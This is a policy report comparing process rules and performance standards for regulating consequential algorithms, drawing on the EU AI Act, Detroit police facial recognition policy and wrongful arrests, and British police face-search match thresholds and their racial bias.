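# Process Rules and Performance Standards for Consequential Algorithms: The Record in Four Fields and What It Implies for Frontier AI

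## Two ways to regulate an algorithm

Police forces use algorithms to match faces, banks use them to score borrowers, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to sort job applications. An error can put someone in a cell overnight, delay a diagnosis, or deny someone a mortgage or a job. Governments regulate such systems in two main ways. They can tell the people who build or use an algorithm what steps to follow, such as getting approval first, keeping records and having a person look at the output. Or they can set a result the algorithm must achieve, such as an error rate below a given figure or a limit on the gap between groups, and leave the method to the firm.

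Governments now face the same choice over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of their rules so far for deploying these models prescribe steps. Governments have regulated facial recognition, credit scoring, medical software and hiring tools for longer, and have tried one or both approaches in each field.

### Steps, results and plans

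A process rule prescribes steps, whatever the result. A few steps recur in rules for algorithms. Authorization means a named person or body must approve a system, or a particular use of it, beforehand. An audit log records each use so that someone else can check it later. Human review means a person must check the algorithm's output before anyone acts on it.

A performance standard sets a pass mark on an outcome metric, which is a measurement of what a system does in use or in a test, such as its error rate. The regulated party chooses how to meet it. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with cars. A law requiring every new car to have a specific type of catalytic converter is a process rule as this report uses the term (regulation scholars call it a design or technology standard), while a law requiring every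 new car to keep its emissions below a set level is a performance standard.

Some process rules let the firm choose the steps. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this type in *Management-Based Regulation*. A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for managing risk. For example, since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to map every stage of production, list what could contaminate the food at each stage, and pick the "critical control points" where they can remove or reduce the hazard. The plant then sets its own limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading is outside the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records.

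Real rules mix these types. The same department added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* on top of the plants' own plans. A federal appeals court struck down the *Salmonella* standard in 2001, partly because it measured contamination already on the raw meat when it reached the plant. Even a single legal requirement can be hard to classify. Montgomery and colleagues quote a court's remark that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights.

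Algorithm laws are especially easy to misclassify when they require a firm to measure an outcome and publish the figure but do not set an acceptable level. Such a law is a process rule, because a firm with a terrible result complies as fully as a firm with a good one. Coglianese and Lazer treat these disclosure duties as an elementary form of management-based regulation when the duties are meant to make managers pay attention to their own results.

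### When each kind should work

Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms usually know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause, but lack the motive to do it. Which rule makes best use of that knowledge then depends on whether the regulator can measure the outcome, or a close proxy for it, accurately and at reasonable cost. It also depends on whether the regulated firms are alike, both in how they operate today and in how stable their technology is over time.

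If the regulator can measure the outcome, a performance standard is viable, and it will generally cost less than a prescribed technology because each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. If the firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out one good method and require it. If both conditions hold, the regulator can use either approach. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules when an industry is varied and changing and its harms are difficult to measure. Meat processing is one such industry. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, perishable meat sometimes ships before the laboratory results come back, and the department regulates products ranging from uncooked ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum have since proposed management-based rules for AI on similar grounds.

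A management-based rule can still fail in exactly the conditions that favour it, since the firm that writes the plan also pays for whatever the plan turns up. Coglianese and Lazer work through the incentive with a small example. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that studying its own operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study has an expected value of $100,000, and the firm will do it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a fix that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value drops to minus $100,000:

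0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for problems. A rule that only makes firms carry out their plans can therefore discourage them from planning at all. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in the most common situation the regulator has to mandate and check both planning and implementation.

The early record of the American food rules suggests how demanding that is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which runs a similar programme for seafood, could inspect each fish processor only once a year and examined a single product line per visit. In about half of those visits the line wasn't running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork. Three years into the programme, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan,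 and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself.

Performance standards have had a much better reputation. Since 1993 US presidents have told agencies to prefer them, and official guidance calls them "generally superior". But *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that the case for them remains largely theoretical and that they can work badly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

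Volkswagen is the standard example. US law capped nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars, and the regulator checked compliance with a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and the company sold about 590,000 vehicles with such software across the 2009 to 2016 model years. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-governmental organisation, tested two Volkswagens on the road. The scheme was discovered after they raised questions about emissions levels, as the California Air Resources Board recounted in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* (2015).

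The Volkswagen scandal should not have been a surprise. In 1998 the EPA had sued the leading makers of heavy-duty truck engines over what Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, call an eerily similar scandal, and the makers agreed to pay $83 million. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese concludes that a performance standard can be no better than the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. That seems right, with two qualifications. Scholars picked these cases because they went wrong, so the cases don't show how often performance standards fail. The emissions limit also helped in the end, because once somebody measured the cars on the road, there was a legal limit to compare the results with.

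A firm can also meet a standard honestly and still do harm. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The first US standard tested only whether children could open them. Manufacturers passed, but many adults also struggled to open the bottles, and some left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test of whether adults could open them.

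### Two kinds of error

Most outcome metrics for algorithms count errors, which come in two kinds. A false positive is a false alarm, such as when a face-matching system wrongly identifies a passer-by as a wanted person. A false negative is a miss, such as when the wanted person walks past and the system reports nothing.

The operator can usually trade false alarms for misses, or the reverse. A face-matching system gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a possible match only if the score is above a cutoff called the match threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The invented figures below are for a camera that scans 10,100 people, 100 of whom are in the police database.

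| Match threshold | False positives (of 10,000 people not in the database) | False positive identification rate | False negatives (of 100 people in the database) | Share of reported matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 2% | 2 | 67% |
| Middle | 50 | 0.5% | 8 | 35% |
| High | 5 | 0.05% | 25 | 6% |

The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the match threshold. At the low setting, this rate is only 2%, and the system finds 98 of the 100 people it should. Yet two out of three of its reports are wrong, because people outside the database outnumber those in it by a hundred to one, and 2% of that larger group produces 200 false reports.

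If a regulator limits only false positives, a firm can comply by moving the threshold without improving anything. Only a better algorithm or better images can reduce both false positives and false negatives. Choosing a threshold also requires judging which error is worse, and the answer is different when a false negative means a missed tumour than when a false positive means a wrongful arrest.

Errors and refusals may also fall more heavily on some groups. Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. A hiring test that rejects far more women than men can qualify unless the employer shows that the job requires what the test measures.

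### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest attempt so far to write one set of rules for consequential algorithms. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in law enforcement, credit, employment and medical devices. Five of the duties on providers of these systems show how the Act divides its requirements between steps the provider must take and results the system must achieve.

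| Article | What the provider must do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, reduce and keep reviewing risks through a documented system | Management-based |
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically logs events | Process (audit log) |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it in use | Process (human oversight) |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it | Outcome metric with no pass mark, so process |
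| 17 | Run a written quality management system | Management-based |

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, comes closest to a performance standard. It requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use, but it sets no required level. Under *Recital 74*, on the same site, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. Article 9 goes slightly further in one respect by requiring testing against thresholds defined in advance, though the provider chooses them. Article 14 rests on the assumption that a person in charge will notice when the machine is wrong, which experimenters have tested directly.

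This leaning towards management is common. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, compared the AI Act with British rules for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and found the same four stages in all of them: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and improve. For newer systems, accuracy may also be the wrong thing to put a number on. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that it is a rather poor fit for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

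None of the five duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, including policing, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported, six days before the duties for the first group were due to start. Lawmakers blamed delays in setting up national authorities and in preparing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. There is no record yet of how the Act's high-risk rules perform, so evidence on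 rules of this type has to come from elsewhere.

### Judging whether a rule worked

People often call a rule a success because firms complied with it, or a failure because something went wrong anyway. Neither is enough, and five questions separate the possibilities better:

- Did people follow it? Most fish processors had not managed to three years into the FDA's programme, and a rule that firms ignore tells us little about what it would do if they obeyed.
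- Did the harm fall? This means the harm itself (wrongful arrests, missed diagnoses, unfair refusals), which can stay put while the official metric improves.
- What did it cost? Compliance spending is the easy part to count. A stricter match threshold also has a cost, in suspects whom the police never find.
- Could firms game it? Volkswagen met a numerical limit only under test. A firm can game a process rule too, by writing a plan that leaves out every hazard an inspector is unlikely to spot.
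- What else could explain the change? Face matching gets more accurate as vendors improve their software, with or without a law.

The last question is usually the hardest to answer. Massachusetts, for instance, requires large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but doesn't require them to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported going ahead with at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the results are self-reported, and some facilities would have made the changes anyway. Comparing them with similar firms the law doesn't cover would give much stronger evidence.

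## Police facial recognition in Detroit: a loose procedure, then a strict one

Detroit's police department has controlled its face searches almost entirely with process rules. It adopted fairly loose rules in 2019, tightened them in 2023 and again in 2024, and published counts of its searches. Under the loose rules, officers followed the procedure and still arrested an innocent woman who was eight months pregnant. Since the department tightened the rules, its detectives have almost stopped using the software.

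### From a photo to an arrest warrant

An investigative search starts with a "probe" photo, usually a still from a security camera that shows an unknown suspect. Software compares the face with those in a database and returns a list of candidates, the people whose faces are most similar. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent.

In Detroit, a detective sends the photo to the department's Crime Intelligence Unit. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024), prepared for the civilian Board of Police Commissioners, describes the unit's controls. An analyst authorizes the search by checking that the request meets the policy, then runs it and compares the candidates it returns with the photo by eye. If one appears to match, a second analyst and then a supervisor review the choice. If both approve, the detective receives the name as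 an "investigative lead".

After that, the ordinary controls of police work apply. The detective may arrange a photo lineup, in which a witness sees the suspect's picture among pictures of other people, known as fillers. If the witness picks the suspect, the detective can ask for an arrest warrant, and the request goes to a senior officer, a prosecutor and a magistrate.

### The 2019 policy and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff

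Detroit bought its facial recognition software in 2017 for $1 million and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The policy that the board approved in 2019 limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and banned using the software on live video. An analyst had to verify any match, a supervisor had to approve it, and the department had to send the board weekly reports. Police could use a match only as a lead and could not arrest someone on that basis alone.

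On 29 January 2023 a man reported that someone had carjacked him at gunpoint after he had spent time with a woman he didn't know. Police obtained petrol station video of a woman returning his stolen phone. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a detailed account of what followed:

- On 2 February an analyst searched with a screenshot from the video. The picture was not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates, which the analyst narrowed to one, Porcha Woodruff. A second analyst and a manager agreed.
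- On 3 February the victim looked at a lineup containing a mugshot of Woodruff from 2015. He picked her and said he was sure.
- On 4 February LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge of the case, requested a warrant. A captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed the warrant.
- On 16 February officers arrested Woodruff. Oliver realised as soon as she saw her that a woman so visibly pregnant could not be the suspect, but felt unable to disregard a valid warrant and couldn't reach the prosecutor. Woodruff left custody that evening and went to hospital with contractions.
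- On 7 March the charges against her ended in dismissal.

The officers had formally met the main requirements of the 2019 policy. Carjacking is a violent crime, and two people had checked the analyst's choice. The match was not the sole basis for the arrest, because a witness had also picked out Woodruff's picture, although he saw it only because of the match.

Police also had information suggesting that Woodruff was not the woman in the video. On 2 February officers arrested a man driving the stolen car, and he identified the woman as a Facebook friend called Trinidad. Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. Oliver had seen no tattoo in the video, but still requested the warrant after reading the record.

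Michigan Public (2023) reported that James White, then the police chief, blamed investigative lapses rather than the software. His explanation is partly fair, since no one should expect a blurry photo to produce a reliable match. But the policy relied on people to catch the software's mistakes, so their failure was also a failure of the policy.

### How a lineup confirms a false match

Detroit had already arrested another innocent man, Robert Williams, after a similar mistake. He became a suspect in a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop when a face search returned his photo as a possible match. Police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. According to BridgeDetroit, the employee had not been there during the theft and was trying to identify a man from surveillance video. He was therefore repeating the comparison that the software had already made, and he made the same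 mistake. (The 2019 policy would have ruled out this search, because shoplifting is not a violent crime.)

Woodruff's case is more worrying because the witness had met the culprit. A witness who guesses in a fair six-photo lineup will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. The risk is higher when software has chosen that suspect from a large database for looking like the culprit. The fillers need only be broadly similar, so the false match is likely to look most like the culprit, and an honest witness can pick it and feel certain.

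The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, made this argument to the court in Woodruff's lawsuit. The judge called its points about the technology compelling but did not rule on them because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt them. She dismissed the suit in August 2025 but called the arrest troubling. Woodruff's lawyer said an appeal was under way, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

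The software, the analysts and the victim were all judging resemblance. Three such checks add much less protection than they appear to, because an innocent person who looks like the culprit can be misidentified in all of them. Phone location records or an alibi would have been a better test, because an innocent lookalike is no more likely to fail it than any other innocent person.

### The 2023 and 2024 rules

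The department first responded in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. According to Insurance Journal (2023), White announced that officers could no longer put images from a face search into a lineup, and that two captains would have to review warrants in these cases. The ban on search images would not have helped Woodruff, because the mugshot in her lineup was not the picture the search had produced. The Detroit Police Department's directive *Facial Recognition* (2023) put the review by two commanding officers into force and also required investigators to establish probable cause by some method other than facial recognition. But it gave eyewitness testimony as an example of such a method, so a detective could still have argued that a lineup was enough.

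The settlement of Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 closed that gap. The city paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported for the Associated Press. It also agreed to the procedures attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The main differences from the rules in force when police arrested Woodruff are these:

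| Stage | February 2023 | Since the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Violent crimes and home invasions only | Same crimes, but the detective must have had training and the analyst must reject an unsuitable photo |
| Choice of lead | A second analyst and a supervisor agree | Same, and the paperwork must disclose anything in the photo that makes the result less reliable |
| Lineup | A match alone could lead to one | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
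| Warrant | A match could not be the sole basis | A match plus a lineup is not enough, two commanding officers must approve, and the lead report goes with the request |

The officer must show the photos one at a time, without knowing which person is the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the Shinola employee. The photos must date from around the time of the crime, which would have excluded a mugshot from 2015. Most importantly, the match was the only evidence police had tying Woodruff to the carjacking before the lineup, so under these rules they should not have held one.

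The settlement's enforcement is also unusually strong for police procedures. The court can enforce it for four years, either side can go back to the judge over a breach, and the department may not weaken the new protections during that time. An officer who breaks the facial recognition directive faces dismissal.

These are still process rules, because the settlement sets no error rate, match threshold or limit on wrongful arrests. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) gives the settlement's goal as eliminating warrants that rest on an unsubstantiated match. That is an outcome the department could measure by counting such warrants, but the settlement requires a count only for cases up to August 2023.

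### Why searches fell

Searches have dropped by 91% since 2023. The totals below come from BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

| Year | Searches | Searches that gave a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2021 | 136 | – |
| 2023 | 100 | 40 |
| 2024 | 28 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The figures for possible matches in 2023 and 2024 come from the Detroit Police Department (2025), which gives slightly different search totals for those years, 102 and 27. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists one search in 2026 as of 5 April, which was in a murder case and produced a lead.

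Both the department and the ACLU credit the stricter policy. Several other explanations are possible, and some are easier to dismiss than others.

Detroit kept using facial recognition after it stopped paying for it in 2022, by which time it had spent almost $2.4 million. It ran about 100 searches the following year, and by 2024 it was using the software through the Michigan State Police.

A shortage of suitable crimes is also unlikely, because detectives had far more eligible cases than they searched. In an earlier year, searches amounted to only about 1% of the city's violent crimes, a researcher told BridgeDetroit for *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*.

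It is harder to rule out that searches moved elsewhere, because Detroit detectives can ask the state police to run them. The department told BridgeDetroit that its reports include those searches, but the public cannot yet check this. The outlet asked the state police for their own count and got a bill for $1,000. It was still waiting for an answer to a narrower request when it published.

The biggest problem with the claim that the settlement caused the drop is that searches fell before it took effect. At the 2023 rate, Detroit would have run about 50 searches in the first half of 2024, but it ran 28 in the whole year. Even if all 28 came before the settlement took effect on 28 June, the rate had already fallen by more than 40%. The August 2023 rules, the publicity around Woodruff and the pending lawsuits must account for much of the early decline, along with any changes officers made because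 they expected the settlement.

The stricter rules probably discouraged searches. A match is less useful to a detective who needs independent evidence before showing it to a witness, and it now brings more paperwork. But the lawsuits and bad press that came at the same time may also have discouraged searches, and nobody has compared Detroit with a similar city that had the lawsuits without the rules.

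### Fewer searches, or safer ones?

Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests, simply because there are fewer chances to make a mistake. Whether each search has become safer is a separate question, and the numbers are too small to answer it. The 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 led to one publicly known wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would produce about 0.1 wrongful arrests:

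37 × (1 ÷ 351) ≈ 0.1

Two years without a new case would therefore be likely even if the new rules did not improve individual searches. However, LaDonna Crutchfield alleges that a false match led to her arrest in January 2024, after the August 2023 rules took effect, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*.

The harm from searching less is just as uncertain. In 2023 White told the police board that the technology had helped officers identify and arrest 16 murder suspects that year, Bridge Michigan reported. If he was right, cutting searches by nine-tenths may have left some killers free. But the department has since told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often a search led to an arrest or a conviction, so nobody can check White's figure or estimate the harm.

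### What the logs showed

Detroit publishes more about its facial recognition searches than most American police forces do, and without its weekly reports the public couldn't see the drop in searches. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) from the end of that year lists the number of searches, the crimes being investigated, leads, policy violations, the source of each photo, and the race and gender of the person in it. According to the report, all nine probe photos in 2025 showed Black males, which matters because many face-matching algorithms make more false matches for Black people.

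But the reports don't record whether police arrested the person identified in a lead, whether that person was guilty, or what other evidence the police had. In this format, Woodruff's case would appear as one robbery search that produced one lead, with no violation of policy.

Fuller records had gaps as well. In Woodruff's lawsuit, the court found no evidence of how the analyst had narrowed 73 candidates to one. The file showed who had approved the choice but not why. The 2023 directive required examiners to detail how they reached their conclusion. The 2024 version instead requires facts about the photos, which are easier to check but don't explain the choice.

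A count of mistaken identifications based on prosecutors' stated reasons for dropping charges would have missed the best-known one in Detroit. Oliver told the prosecutor the morning after the arrest that they had the wrong woman. Insurance Journal reported that the prosecutor's office later said it dropped the charges because the victim did not appear in court.

The settlement required the department to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, using the Crime Intelligence Unit's log, and to record what independent evidence supported each one. If it found none, it had to tell the prosecutor. The audit could show how often the old procedure failed, and it was due around the end of 2024. In 2026 a spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary. The settlement does not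 require the department to publish the findings, and none have appeared.

Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026).

So far, lawsuits have revealed more than the routine logs have. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the exchange of evidence in Williams's case exposed systemic failures in how Detroit used the software and trained its detectives.

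### Other police forces

Officers could follow Detroit's 2019 policy and still arrest the wrong person, but police elsewhere have often ignored their own rules. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises a January 2025 Washington Post investigation, which found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on a facial recognition match alone, contrary to local standards. In the eight wrongful arrests the Post examined, police failed to check an alibi in six and to collect key evidence in five. Some officers described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

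These cases show that a written ban on relying on a match alone is not enough to stop police from doing so. They can't show how often police break the ban, because reporters found only cases that left evidence, most departments don't have to report their searches, and few keep records of them.

Federal agencies had similar gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress, reported in 2021 that 13 of the 14 agencies using outside organisations' systems did not track which systems their employees used. In 2023 it reported that seven federal law enforcement agencies had begun using outside face-search services without requiring staff to take facial recognition training.

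A police log also does not record searches run by people outside the department. In a letter to the police in Montgomery County, Maryland, the ACLU (2026) describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who had never been to Maryland. A bank investigating fraudulent withdrawals circulated an alert, and an unidentified respondent suggested Williams as a suspect after using facial recognition. One detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and wanted separate verification, but the ACLU found no sign that anyone did this. The application for charges did not mention facial recognition. It said that the bank's investigator had identified Williams as a suspect and that a detective had confirmed the identification by comparing photos. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last of the charges.

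The magistrate in that case could not have applied a rule about face matches, because nobody had disclosed the match. The ACLU's letter, which argues Williams's side, also cites a Reno case that came to light in 2026. An officer there used a casino's face identification system and arrested the wrong man. Controls on a police department's own software would not necessarily cover either search.

Montgomery County had no facial recognition policy when its officers sought the warrant for Williams. It has one now, and Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" before a match can support probable cause. The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to specify that a lineup held after a face search doesn't count as such evidence. Detroit closed the same gap in 2024.

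## British police face matching: setting an error threshold

Detroit's rules govern what officers do with a face match but set no limit on errors. British police chiefs tried to control errors by raising the match threshold of the national face-search system in 2024, after a test found racial bias in it. A month later they reversed the change because searches were producing too few leads. Britain also has a national limit on false alerts from police cameras that scan crowds. Police forces meet it easily, but it is so loose that a system could comply even if most of its alerts were wrong.

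### Testing the national database

British police search the Police National Database with stills from CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. An algorithm from Cognitec compares each face with about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they detain. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales.

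The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test using photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database, to see how often the system missed them, and 3,914 for volunteers whose photo was not, to see how often it returned the wrong person.

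With no threshold, the correct person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But such a system always returns somebody, even when the person in the photo isn't in the database. A threshold allows it to return nobody. The results below are per 1,000 searches.

| Match threshold | Correct match returned (person in database) | False candidate, all groups (person not in database) | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
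|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database has about a 1 in 10 chance of returning an innocent person, compared with about 1 in 2,500 for a White person. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false candidate in the test, but also removed 71 correct matches per 1,000.

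The higher setting also creates a gap between ethnic groups in how often the system finds the right person. At 0.9 it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers it should have found, 91.3% of the White volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. A miss helps the suspect and hurts the victim, while a false candidate puts a stranger at risk because their custody photo resembles someone else.

That stranger usually has the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the photo, so the harm also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the top-ranked false candidates if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, although they account for about 1% of arrests among the groups tested. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of arrests.

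### A month at the higher threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold and reversed the order the following month. Citing the council's documents, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

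The council and the Home Office refused to say which threshold police now use. The Home Office's summary gives the share of correct matches at the operational setting as over 99%. In the laboratory's results, that fits a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems too mild if those circumstances include the setting police use every day.

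The police had a serious case for the reversal. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but said it had badly damaged operational effectiveness. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now returned results of limited benefit. A missed match can leave a violent offender free, and as of November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

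Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), replied that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias, and pointed out that incorrect matches also waste police time. The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

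Neither side cited how many of the lost matches were correct, which would do most to settle the argument. After the change, 42 fewer searches in every 100 returned a candidate. The higher threshold worked as intended if nearly all of those candidates were innocent, but it lost police many correct leads if many were culprits.

### Why the drop was so large

In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about 7% of correct matches. When the police raised their threshold, three-quarters of the searches that would previously have returned a possible match returned none. The police may not have used exactly those two settings, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

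One reason is that the figures measure different things. The laboratory's 7% covers only correct matches, while the police figure covers every search that returned anyone, including those in which the culprit wasn't in the database and every candidate was innocent. A higher threshold is supposed to eliminate such results.

The national database also produces more false candidates, because it holds about 105 times as many photos as the test database and therefore more lookalikes. In a later test of live cameras, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses a simple rule: while the false positive rate is small, it rises in proportion to the number of photos. If the rule holds for the national database, the 2 false candidates per 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.85 become about 210:

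0.002 × (19,000,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 0.21

At 0.8 the rate is too high for the rule to work, but most searches for someone outside the database would probably return an innocent person. Even at 0.9, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,300, which would mean roughly 80 false positives per 1,000 searches of the full-size database. These are rough estimates, since the real database contains a different mix of people.

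Photo quality also explains some of the drop, and that part of the loss is real. The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp, showed the whole face and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. They were also all taken in 2022, whereas a real custody photo may be years older than the crime. A blurred CCTV still gets a lower similarity score even when the match is correct, so a strict threshold will miss many more culprits in real searches than it did in the test.

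Forces may also define a possible match differently. One might count every candidate the software returns, and another only those an officer finds plausible. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that Police Scotland searched the same database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, and that about 98% of its searches gave no potential match. The police chiefs' figure from before the change implies a share of only 44%.

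A match threshold is therefore not a performance standard. The same threshold of 0.9 produces different error rates with 180,000 good photos and with 19 million of mixed quality. A performance standard would have capped the false positive identification rate in actual use, overall and for each group, and let the police meet it with better photos, a better algorithm or a higher threshold. Instead the police chiefs chose a setting. Their forces lost leads, while the people who benefited never knew that their photos had stopped coming up, so it isn't surprising that the forces won.

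No outside body was able to object. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The police chiefs had found out 14 months before the ICO did.

### Did human review make the bias harmless?

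The Home Office's main defence is that people, not the algorithm, make the decisions. A trained operator reviews the possible matches, an investigating officer then reviews them too, and police must find other evidence before they act. The Home Office says the police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias.

The required checks did not prevent the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. Police arrested him for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after face-search software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the case became public in February 2026. Either officers skipped the checks or the checks failed. As in Detroit, checking where the suspect had been would have been a better test than comparing the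 faces again.

One arrest can't show how often this happens. Better evidence came in November 2026 from His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces. Its findings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), contradict the Home Office on each step:

- Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries before they acted on it.
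- Some did too little to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.
- Users uploaded blurred photos and photos containing several faces, which made reliable matches less likely.
- The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

The inspectors also found that police did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, leaving officers with about 216,000 sets of candidates to check. When the software returns more innocent people, the system relies more on these officers, who may not know the rules.

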